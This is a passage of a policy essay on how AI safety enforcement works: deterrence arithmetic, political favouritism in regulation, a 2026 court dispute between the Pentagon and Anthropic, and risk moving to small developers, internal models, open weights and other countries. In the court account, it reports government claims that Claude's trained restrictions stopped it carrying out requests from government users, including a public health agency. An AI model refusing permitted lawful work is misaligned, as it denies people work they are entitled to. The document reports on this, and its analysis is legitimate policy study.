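### What arbitrary penalties do to the reason to comply

Suppose a firm that violates a rule faces punishment with probability *p*, and a firm that complies faces it with probability *q*. Complying then costs *c* + *q* × *D*, where *c* is the cost of compliance and *D* is the fine, while violating costs *p* × *D*. The firm complies if and only if

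*c* ≤ (*p* − *q*) × *D*.

With a compliance cost of 20, a fine of 100 and a 50% chance of punishment for violators, a firm that is safe from wrongful punishment will comply, because complying costs 20 and violating costs 50 on average. If compliant firms have a 35% chance of punishment (*q*), complying costs 55 on average, and the firm saves 5 by violating. Violating becomes cheaper once *q* exceeds 30%. Honest inspection errors also raise *q*. A firm can often reduce those errors by keeping better records, but better records won't protect it from a political grudge.

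In this example, political punishment replaces ordinary enforcement, for instance because inspectors spend their time on companies that ministers dislike. Political punishment does less damage when it is added to ordinary enforcement. A violator with a 35% chance of a political fine and a separate 50% chance of getting caught has a 67.5% chance of at least one. If the regulator can fine the firm only once, violating still raises its expected fine by 32.5, so it complies. The chance of a political fine would have to exceed 60% before the firm stopped complying.

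Favouritism lowers *p*, the chance of punishment. If a firm's political friends cut that chance from 50% to 10%, its expected loss from violating falls to 10. Even if it spends 8 on keeping those friends, the total of 18 is less than the cost of compliance. Among AI developers, the favour also puts rivals that run safety tests at a greater competitive disadvantage.

### Political bias in environmental enforcement

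Candidates win American presidential elections state by state, so a president has most to gain from pleasing voters in closely divided "battleground" states. In *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulations*, Gulen and Myers (2024) tested whether this affects enforcement of the Clean Water Act. They describe their data in *Do Battleground States Get a Break from Regulators?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). The data come from a federal permit system whose records go back to at least 1976 and include cases where a facility discharged more pollution than its permit allowed.

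Battleground states might have cleaner industries, so Gulen and Myers compared similar facilities on either side of a border between a battleground state and another state. Regulators were less likely to find facilities on the battleground side in violation, partly because their permits set looser limits. A discharge that was legal there could break the rules across the border. A count of fines or inspections would miss this kind of favour, because the regulator grants it before anyone breaks a rule.

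A company can choose to support a politician more easily than a facility can choose to be in a battleground state. Heitz, Wang and Wang, in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, studied companies with links to candidates in close elections. Luck plays a large part in who wins such elections, so companies linked to the winner should otherwise resemble companies linked to the loser. Later differences in enforcement are therefore probably due to the connection.

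The connected companies had similar emissions to the others and faced as many investigations, but regulators took less enforcement action against them and imposed lower penalties. The leniency came after the investigations, so a published list of investigations alone would not have revealed it.

Connected companies didn't pollute more, which is somewhat reassuring, although the deterrence formula predicts that they would. Perhaps the fines were too small to matter, or emissions depended on equipment that takes years to replace. A frontier developer can drop a safety test much faster than a factory can change its equipment, so it could take advantage of a political connection sooner.

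Neither study shows that unequal treatment is usually corrupt, and Kang and Silveira's work on Californian water penalties suggests that much of it isn't.

### Long tolerance followed by a crackdown

Political favour can also change over time for a whole industry. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes how China's regulation of its technology companies swung from lax to harsh and back. Regulators follow the Communist Party's top leaders. While those leaders wanted growth, regulators mostly left the big internet platforms alone. When the leaders turned against the platforms in late 2020, agencies rushed to show their loyalty and went too far. The leaders then eased off as the economic damage became clear.

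Chinese authorities stopped the share offering of the finance company Ant Group in November 2020, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation in a speech. In April 2021, they fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma had also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. For years, Alibaba had pressed merchants not to sell on rival platforms, so the fine punished real conduct, but politics heavily influenced its timing.

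Swings between tolerance and crackdowns produce little compliance for the amount of punishment. Suppose a violator has a 5% chance of punishment in a tolerant year and a 90% chance in a crackdown. In both, the fine is 100 and compliance costs 20. If one year in ten brings a crackdown, a firm that can adjust quickly complies in that year and violates in the other nine. It would have more reason to comply in tolerant years if it could later be punished for old violations. But if it thinks crackdowns depend on the leaders' mood, it may spend its money on staying in favour instead.

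### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented political conflict between a government and a frontier developer is over military purchasing. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms of use for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets on its own.

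In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that allows the government to shut a supplier out of contracts. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring it essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

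President Trump responded the next day by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The Justice Department described the designation much more narrowly in court than Hegseth had in public. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

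### The case for treating Claude as a security risk

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the argument that commanders need to know a tool will work when they order its use. The court noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way.

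Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Even if Anthropic is entirely sincere about its restrictions, the Pentagon could still be unsure what Claude would do, which is a good reason to buy from someone else.

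The evidence for a risk of sabotage was weaker. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before use. When Claude refused requests from a public health agency, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Amodei had also confirmed that Anthropic didn't object to the use of Claude in the disputed operation. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

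### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two statutes, each with its own route of appeal. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. In April, a panel of the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an account of the case by the legal database Clearinghouse, quotes the panel's reference to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict. The same panel upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September.

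| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | A designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Whose interference counts as a risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main reason for the government's action, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
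| Ruling | Unconstitutional retaliation, and unlawful on other grounds | Lawful |

Both courts agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the government had done so because of that advocacy.

Judge Lin relied heavily on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, the government's only written justification. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk from before the dispute became public. The government's other actions also didn't suggest that it feared sabotage. It had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote,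 "we are very close here".

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in Washington, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), emphasised the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term.

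Katsas's timeline convincingly explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It explains less well why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which would not have made military systems more reliable. Judge Lin's case included that ban, so the two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, although they do conflict on whether the designations punished speech.

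Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington because she thought the statute didn't authorise the action, so she didn't decide the free speech question. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). No decision had emerged by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

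### What other developers might learn from it

The dispute began with a purchase, but Judge Lin held that the measures before her went beyond a customer's choice of supplier and were an exercise of sovereign power. Nobody accused Anthropic of breaking a safety rule, so the case isn't evidence of how penalties for unsafe conduct affect compliance. But developers weigh threats from different parts of government together. A company that compares a $1 million fine in California with the loss of billions in revenue will focus more on whoever controls that revenue.

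How a developer can avoid such a loss depends on which court is right. If the Pentagon acted because of the contract, a developer can protect itself by accepting whatever terms the government wants, though this could remove a safeguard. If the Pentagon acted because of the criticism, a developer can keep its restrictions but should stay quiet about them, though its silence could deprive the public of warnings from people who understand the technology.

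Punishing developers for their restrictions could also weaken safety rules, even if every developer follows them. California holds developers to safety frameworks they write themselves, so a developer that expected to be punished for a restriction could leave it out of its framework and still comply.

There is little evidence yet that any of this has happened. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about misuse, though they had an interest in freer debate. CCIA, a technology industry association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns of greater uncertainty for government contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's own warning that American companies now risk punishment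 for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A better test would be whether other developers removed restrictions from their terms or commented less on military uses after February 2026.

### What American law allows

American courts give enforcement agencies wide freedom to choose their cases. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it hadn't approved for executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review such a refusal, because an agency has to decide how best to use its staff and which cases it can win. Congress can limit this freedom by writing enforcement priorities into a statute. Unless it does, a developer that thinks a federal agency is sparing its rival can rarely get a court to intervene.

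A developer that is itself the target can contest the penalty, but it will struggle to win by arguing that others did the same. Two criminal cases set the standard for claims of selective prosecution:

- *Wayte v. United States* (1985) concerned men who had failed to register for possible military service. The government prosecuted only those who had reported themselves or whom others had reported. David Wayte, who had written to officials to announce his refusal, argued that this punished protest. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a defendant must show both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. It isn't enough that officials knew their policy would fall mostly on vocal objectors.
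- In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences wanted the prosecutors' files. They showed that all 24 such cases their public defender's office had closed in 1991 involved black defendants. The Supreme Court refused, because they hadn't identified people of other races whom the government could have prosecuted but didn't.

*Wayte* suggests that a regulator could legally concentrate on developers that disclose their own failures, even though this would discourage disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have difficulty challenging the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of them merely because other developers were not investigated. Under *Armstrong*, they would also need to identify a developer that had a similar incident and went unpunished, and in an industry with a handful of companies there may not be one.

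Claims of retaliation for speech are easier to win, as the California ruling shows, partly because officials sometimes explain their motives in public. They can also succeed when a regulator offers leniency as an inducement. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if true, this would violate the First Amendment. An AI regulator may offer leniency in exchange for better security, but not for silence or for cutting ties with a critic.

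### Equal treatment in Europe

EU law demands more consistency. Under the principle of equal treatment, the Commission must treat comparable situations alike unless it has an objective reason not to. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that when the Commission publishes guidelines on fines, it can't depart from them in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. Under the AI Act, the court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine on an AI provider.

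This doesn't oblige the Commission to pursue every violator at once. A company that broke the law generally can't escape its fine by pointing to another that wasn't punished. But if the Commission is stricter with companies that declined its code of practice, it needs an objective reason, such as gaps in its knowledge of their safeguards, rather than annoyance at their refusal.

### Criteria that separate conduct from favouritism

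A published criterion helps guard against favouritism if a developer can change the outcome by changing its safety practices, and if officials who disagree about the developer would still apply the criterion the same way. Late incident reports, false statements, refused access and unrepaired security flaws all qualify, as does a model's score on a test that every developer has to take.

"Trust", "attitude" and "the national interest" aren't acceptable criteria for enforcement, because an official could fault almost any company on them. "Cooperation" is acceptable only if the regulator defines it as specific acts, such as answering questions by the deadline. Size is acceptable as a fixed threshold that reflects how much harm a model could do. A regulator that worries about foreign developers because it can't inspect their offices should use access as its criterion, so that it treats a foreign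 developer that opens its offices the same as a domestic one.

The Pentagon could have turned its concern about Claude into a criterion of this kind by requiring every AI supplier to disclose which lawful military tasks its model would refuse, and excluding any model that refused a task the Pentagon considered essential. Anthropic might still have lost its contracts, but the same rule would have applied to its competitors, and newspaper interviews would not have affected the result.

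The environmental studies suggest that a regulator should publish more than its criteria for opening investigations, because favouritism can enter earlier or later.

| Stage | How a favoured developer could benefit | What the regulator could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | A weaker safety framework or a longer deadline | Each exemption and extension, with the reason |
| Choosing whom to investigate | No investigation after a serious incident | The events that normally lead to an investigation, and each case in which one didn't |
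| Setting penalties | A smaller fine for the same violation | The usual fine for each type of violation, and the reason for every change to it |

There are too few frontier developers for anyone to detect bias statistically the way Gulen and Myers did. The regulator could instead record, before it acts against one developer, whether each of the others meets the same criterion and what it intends to do about them. It might have to keep some of this confidential while cases are open. A court or legislative committee could later examine the record, and a developer that suspected discrimination would have the comparison that the defendants in *Armstrong* couldn't produce.

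## Displacement to developers and activities that regulators see less well

Even fair enforcement can move risk instead of removing it. This displacement happens when risky activity shifts away from the firms or places where enforcement is strict. For example, a developer might leave a dangerous project to a smaller company, keep a model for its own staff instead of releasing it, or move the work abroad.

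### When displacement cancels the benefit

Suppose 100 units of AI activity carry a risk of 1 each, for a total of 100. Enforcement cuts the risk to 0.6 for each unit that stays under supervision, but a unit that leaves carries a risk of 2. If *x* units leave, the total is

0.6 × (100 − *x*) + 2 × *x* = 60 + 1.4 × *x*.

If 15 units leave, total risk falls to 81. Enforcement is still worthwhile, but it reduces risk by only about half as much as it would have if none had left. If more than about 29 units leave, total risk is higher than it was without enforcement.

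The break-even point depends heavily on how risky the activity becomes after it leaves. If its risk rises to 4, enforcement does net harm once 12 units have left. If its risk stays at 1, enforcement never does net harm, however much leaves. Displacement is therefore a reason to abandon enforcement only if moving makes the activity more dangerous, for example because the new developer has worse security.

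For frontier AI, nobody has measured the original risk, the reduction in risk among developers who stay, the share of activity that leaves, or the risk of that activity afterwards. The example also gives every unit the same starting risk, but the riskiest projects probably have the most reason to leave. If the 15 departing units had started at a risk of 3 and doubled to 6, total risk would have risen from 130 to 141.

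### Developers who make themselves hard to inspect

A developer can also escape scrutiny without moving anything. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, analysed a firm that can spend money on making accidental violations less likely or on making them harder for an inspector to prove. A factory might buy the surrounding land to keep remote sensors further away. An AI developer might keep fewer test logs or discuss problems only through its lawyers.

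The firm chooses its care *e* and its opacity *n* to minimise

*e* + *λ* × *n* + *π*(*e*) × *μ* × *p*(*t*, *n*) × *f*.

Here *λ* is the price of opacity, *π*(*e*) is the chance of a violation, *μ* is the chance of an inspection and *f* is the fine. The chance *p* that inspecting a violator leads to a penalty rises with the inspection's thoroughness *t* and falls with opacity.

More frequent inspections give the firm a reason to increase both care and opacity. But opacity reduces what the firm loses from a violation, which weakens its reason to be careful. Care therefore rises by less than the regulator expects and can even fall. Higher fines have the same drawback, because *μ* and *f* enter the formula in the same way. More thorough inspections always increase care in this model, because Heyes assumes that they also reduce the protection the firm gets from extra opacity.

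Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose the fine is €1 billion, and a developer that spends *e* million euros on care has a 1/(1 + *e*) chance of a violation. If the developer spends nothing on opacity, an ordinary inspection always finds a violation. Every €10 million it spends on opacity halves the chance of detection in an ordinary inspection, but reduces it by only a quarter in a thorough one.

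| Inspections | Spending on care | Spending on opacity | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20% chance | €13.1 million | None | 7.1% |
| Ordinary, 40% chance | €13.4 million | €9.4 million | 6.9% |
| Ordinary, 80% chance | €13.4 million | €19.4 million | 6.9% |
| Thorough, 40% chance | €19.0 million | None | 5.0% |

When ordinary inspections double from 40% to 80%, the developer spends another €10 million on opacity. This halves its chance of detection and leaves its expected penalty for a violation unchanged, so it takes no more care than before. Thorough inspections make opacity a poor use of money, so the developer spends more on care instead.

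Heyes also points out that firms are slow to change how opaque a factory is to inspectors, because much of that depends on how the plant is built. A new inspection campaign may therefore look successful until firms rebuild their plants. A software company can change what it records much faster, so an AI regulator should be wary of good results from its first round of inspections.

The easiest way for AI developers to keep regulators from seeing problems may be not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law applies only to models with proven dangerous properties, developers have a reason to avoid testing for those properties or disclosing them.

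### Evidence from lending and air pollution

American banking offers a fairly clear case of displacement. In March 2013, regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. Under the guidance, debt above six times a company's yearly earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) would raise concerns in most industries. *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that after regulators clarified the guidance in November 2014, the large, closely supervised banks cut this lending and some of it moved to lenders that weren't banks.

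They found no evidence that the new lenders had laxer standards, so the loans may not have become riskier by moving. But those lenders borrowed more from banks after the guidance, and may have used the money to fund the loans, which would have returned part of the risk to the banks. Something similar could happen in AI if a supervised developer rents out computing power or sells access to its models to a smaller company that takes the risks.

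Air pollution rules had a similar effect on factories. Since 1978, the US government has classified counties each year by whether they meet national air quality standards, and plants in counties that fail face stricter equipment requirements. In *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries*, Becker and Henderson (2000) used plant records from 1963 to 1992 to study industries that contribute to ozone pollution. The number of new plants in these industries fell by 26–45% in the counties that failed. Activity shifted towards cleaner counties and, within the failing counties, towards small single-plant firms, which regulators watched less closely.

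Becker and Henderson counted plants, so their results don't show whether total harm rose or fell. Pollution that moves to a cleaner county may do less damage there. A small plant may pollute more per unit but produce fewer units. Both studies show that displacement can be substantial, but neither measures everything needed to calculate net risk.

### Developers below the thresholds

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure. According to California State Assembly records, a committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups. Later amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold,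 according to an Assembly analysis.

A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before its revenue reaches SB 53's $500 million threshold. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large developer can't avoid the threshold by moving a project into a subsidiary. It could still invest in an independent start-up, and staff who want to work with fewer restrictions could leave to join one.

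The compute threshold now looks weaker than the revenue threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic staff clarified that the figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

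This probably doesn't remove Anthropic from SB 53, because training a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the law's duties to publish a safety framework and to report on new models concern models above that threshold. If most of the year's Claude models fall below it, Anthropic may have no duty under SB 53 to publish a report on them, though it could do so voluntarily. A rival that matched those models without ever crossing the threshold wouldn't be covered at all.

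The EU is less exposed to this displacement because its threshold is lower. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that level.

Lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ would bring in more models and more small companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October that a draft federal bill with that threshold would eventually cover start-ups far from the frontier, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

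Any compute threshold also needs rules for counting. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs or compute used to generate artificial training data. They expect that developers may have an incentive to keep models just below the threshold, and that regulators would then have to audit training records to catch them. Measuring a model's quality directly doesn't solve the problem of avoidance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. As Kaplan notes, this measure doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so a developer near the limit could shift effort to that stage.

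### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model for months without releasing it. Staff may run it with fewer safeguards than customers get and let it write code, start training runs or operate other AI systems. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how the rules of 2025 treated such use:

- The EU AI Act seems to cover many internal systems, but a developer has to send a detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators rely mainly on the developer's general safety framework.
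- SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, without the underlying test data. Important terms such as "extensively" have no definition.
- A federal bill introduced in September 2025 allowed enforcement only once a developer had released a system outside the company.

A developer's internal models can be much more capable than its public ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, that appear in charts Anthropic published in December. The November model scored clearly higher than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

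Enforcement may not lead developers to keep many models internal. A developer is unlikely to give up the revenue from a leading model to avoid writing a report. But it might delay the release and use the model in the meantime to build the next one. Rules that become much stricter at release make that delay more attractive.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing this displacement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what is happening inside AI companies, and describes a plan to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help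 competitors. The public therefore had to trust METR's judgement, though a regulator with the same access could have read the evidence.

### Open weights that others modify

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model. They can remove its safeguards for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. They may do this anonymously, and no regulator can recall the copies.

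Lawmakers and regulators have tended to set a high bar for treating someone who modifies a model as its developer. Under California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a modified version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model only if the modification cost more than $10 million. The European Commission's guidelines suggest, as a rough test, that a modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Most people who remove a model's safeguards would fall far below both thresholds.

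Strict enforcement could increase this activity in two ways. Users refused by a supervised service might switch to a modified open model, or a developer might publish weights and leave risky applications to others. The second seems less likely for a leading model, because its developer would lose much of the revenue from selling access. Users who switch could pose much more risk, because the service's safeguards would no longer apply to them and the company could no longer notice their misuse.

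### Product lines with fewer checks

A company can also divide a dangerous capability among products that look harmless separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that knows no dangerous biology, and a weaker model that does. The two might look alarming only in combination. They also question whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model merely because each took less computing power to train.

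Small models can be capable too. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the mini models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A regulator that examined only each company's flagship model would miss them.

### Gaps in coverage are not yet displacement

So far, these are mostly gaps that activity could move into. Showing displacement would require evidence that activity moved because of enforcement. Anthropic has good commercial reasons to train models with less computing power and would probably have done so without SB 53. Developers also used models internally and published weights before any of these laws existed. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August, so there has been little enforcement to avoid.

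| Destination | What would suggest displacement |
|---|---|
| Developers below the thresholds | Training runs bunching just under 10²⁶ operations after the law took effect, but not before |
| Internal use | Longer delays between training and release where release brings stricter checks |
| Open weights | Users switching to modified models soon after a regulator restricts a hosted service |
| Other product lines | A capability reappearing in an unsupervised product after a regulator acts against the flagship |

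With so few frontier developers, even these patterns could have other explanations. A developer might have delayed a release to fix a safety problem, which is what the regulator wanted. Internal emails or planning documents that mention the threshold would be better evidence than the patterns alone.

### The limits that money and chips impose

Frontier AI development is arguably harder to displace than lending. A bank's customer can borrow elsewhere within weeks, but a frontier developer needs large data centres, scarce chips and specialised staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and count only five to ten American companies that build them. If a regulator is strict with one of these companies, few others can take over its work, and the regulator probably knows all of them.

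Training efficiency weakens this argument. If an Nvidia H100, an older AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. With 30,000 chips, it would take just over three months. The cost estimate excludes staff, experiments and failed runs, which can easily cost more than the final run. Such a run is still too expensive for a typical start-up, but a well-funded one could afford it.

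backslashN draws a gloomy conclusion for plans that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need too little computing for such monitoring to catch them. That seems premature, since copying Anthropic's efficiency also requires knowing how Anthropic achieved it. But a regulator shouldn't assume that today's short list of developers will stay short.

The argument also doesn't apply to internal use or other product lines, because a company can keep a model in-house or put a capability into a different product without new chips.

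### Covering whole companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the rules to companies instead of individual models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules could then extend to everything the company does with AI, including its internal models, its small models, and its protection of research secrets.

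Regulating developers according to their research spending would close most of the gaps in oversight inside large companies. A start-up with investors' money and no revenue would also be covered once its spending was high enough. A company trying to stay at the frontier can't easily cut its research budget to escape regulation. Regulators would still have to combine the spending of related companies, because developers could otherwise divide their research among several of them.

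The $1 billion threshold may be too high, however. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $140 million, a company could complete several a year and stay below the threshold. A lower one would cover that company but give regulators more firms to supervise. One compromise is to require smaller developers only to register their most capable models and answer questions about them, and to reserve the full set of duties for the largest. Whole-company coverage also can't reach anonymous people who modify open weights, so a regulator would have to examine the original developer's decision to publish the weights.

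California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations, published on 18 November, for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Testing during training would reduce the advantage of keeping a model inside the company. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

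### Keeping some random checks on everyone

A regulator that inspects only the developers it already suspects can't tell whether risk is growing elsewhere. It could reserve a small part of its budget for random checks on developers with good records and on those below the thresholds. Suppose it examines four of 40 smaller developers each year, chosen at random. If ten of the 40 have serious weaknesses, it has a 70% chance each year of examining at least one of them. Over several years, the checks would give it a rough idea of whether smaller developers were taking on riskier work and how well they handled it.

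Random checks wouldn't deter much where fines are as low as California's. They are mainly useful for gathering information, so they should supplement targeted inspections, which the Gujarat study found more effective.

Heyes's result suggests that these checks should be few and thorough. Inspectors could pick one internal model at random and trace it from its training records to every system that used it. They would compare the developer's account with its computing bills as they went. A developer that had left the model off its register, or kept no usable logs, would have to explain why. For open-weight models, the regulator can download a random sample of popular modified versions without anyone's permission and test how many of the original safeguards still work.

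## Displacement to other countries

People who warn that strict enforcement will drive AI abroad can mean four different things. A company may move its headquarters, or it may keep its headquarters where it is and train its models in another country. It may decide not to release a product in the country with strict enforcement. Or users in that country may switch to a foreign model.

| Change | What could become more dangerous | Who bears the risk |
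|---|---|---|
| The company moves | Everything the developer does, if its new host supervises it less | Everyone, because a catastrophe can cross borders |
| Training moves | Theft of the model, or its escape during testing, if security abroad is worse | Everyone |
| The developer withholds a product | Attacks from abroad, if local defenders can't use or study the model | People in the strict market, who also lose the product's benefits |
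| Users switch to a foreign model | Misuse, if the foreign model has weaker safeguards | Those users and anyone they could harm |

Moving only the headquarters may change little, since inspectors can still visit any staff and data centres left behind. Withholding a product from a strict country makes misuse there harder, but someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack a hospital in that country. Defenders without access may also fall behind. In July, Pulcini (2026) reported in *OpenAI offre GPT 5.6 a Ue* that the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model, although OpenAI had offered the agency GPT-5.6 for testing. This report doesn't show that European rules caused the delay.

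### Rules that follow the customer

The EU AI Act applies wherever a company is based, so a French developer that moved to Dubai and trained its models there would still have to comply to sell them in Paris. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has a similar reach. It covers companies outside the EU when they handle personal data in order to offer goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU, as Rome's civil court explains (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

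A developer can therefore escape these rules only by giving up its European customers. Let *M* be its yearly profit from those customers before subtracting the compliance cost *c*. It can comply and keep *M* − *c*, violate and expect *M* − *p* × *D*, or leave and earn nothing. It complies if and only if *c* is no more than *p* × *D* and no more than *M*.

Suppose a developer earns €500 million a year in Europe, of which €40 million comes from Italy, and complying with a safety rule costs €100 million. If Italy alone imposed the rule, the developer would leave Italy. If the whole EU imposed it, the developer would stay, and it would comply if the expected penalty were at least €100 million. Small countries therefore gain a lot from regulating together. A country can also copy a larger market's rules, because a developer that already complies there would spend little more to comply in the smaller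 country.

A rule tied to location is easier to avoid. If a government regulated only training within its borders, a developer could train a model in a rented data centre abroad and still sell it at home. Customers can also use foreign offices to avoid such rules. Santucci (2026) reported in *Vendevano modelli ad aziende cinesi bandite* that OpenAI and Google had been selling their models to Chinese companies that were on an American blacklist but had offices abroad. A ban based on the customer's address would not cover such sales.

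### Providers with nothing to seize

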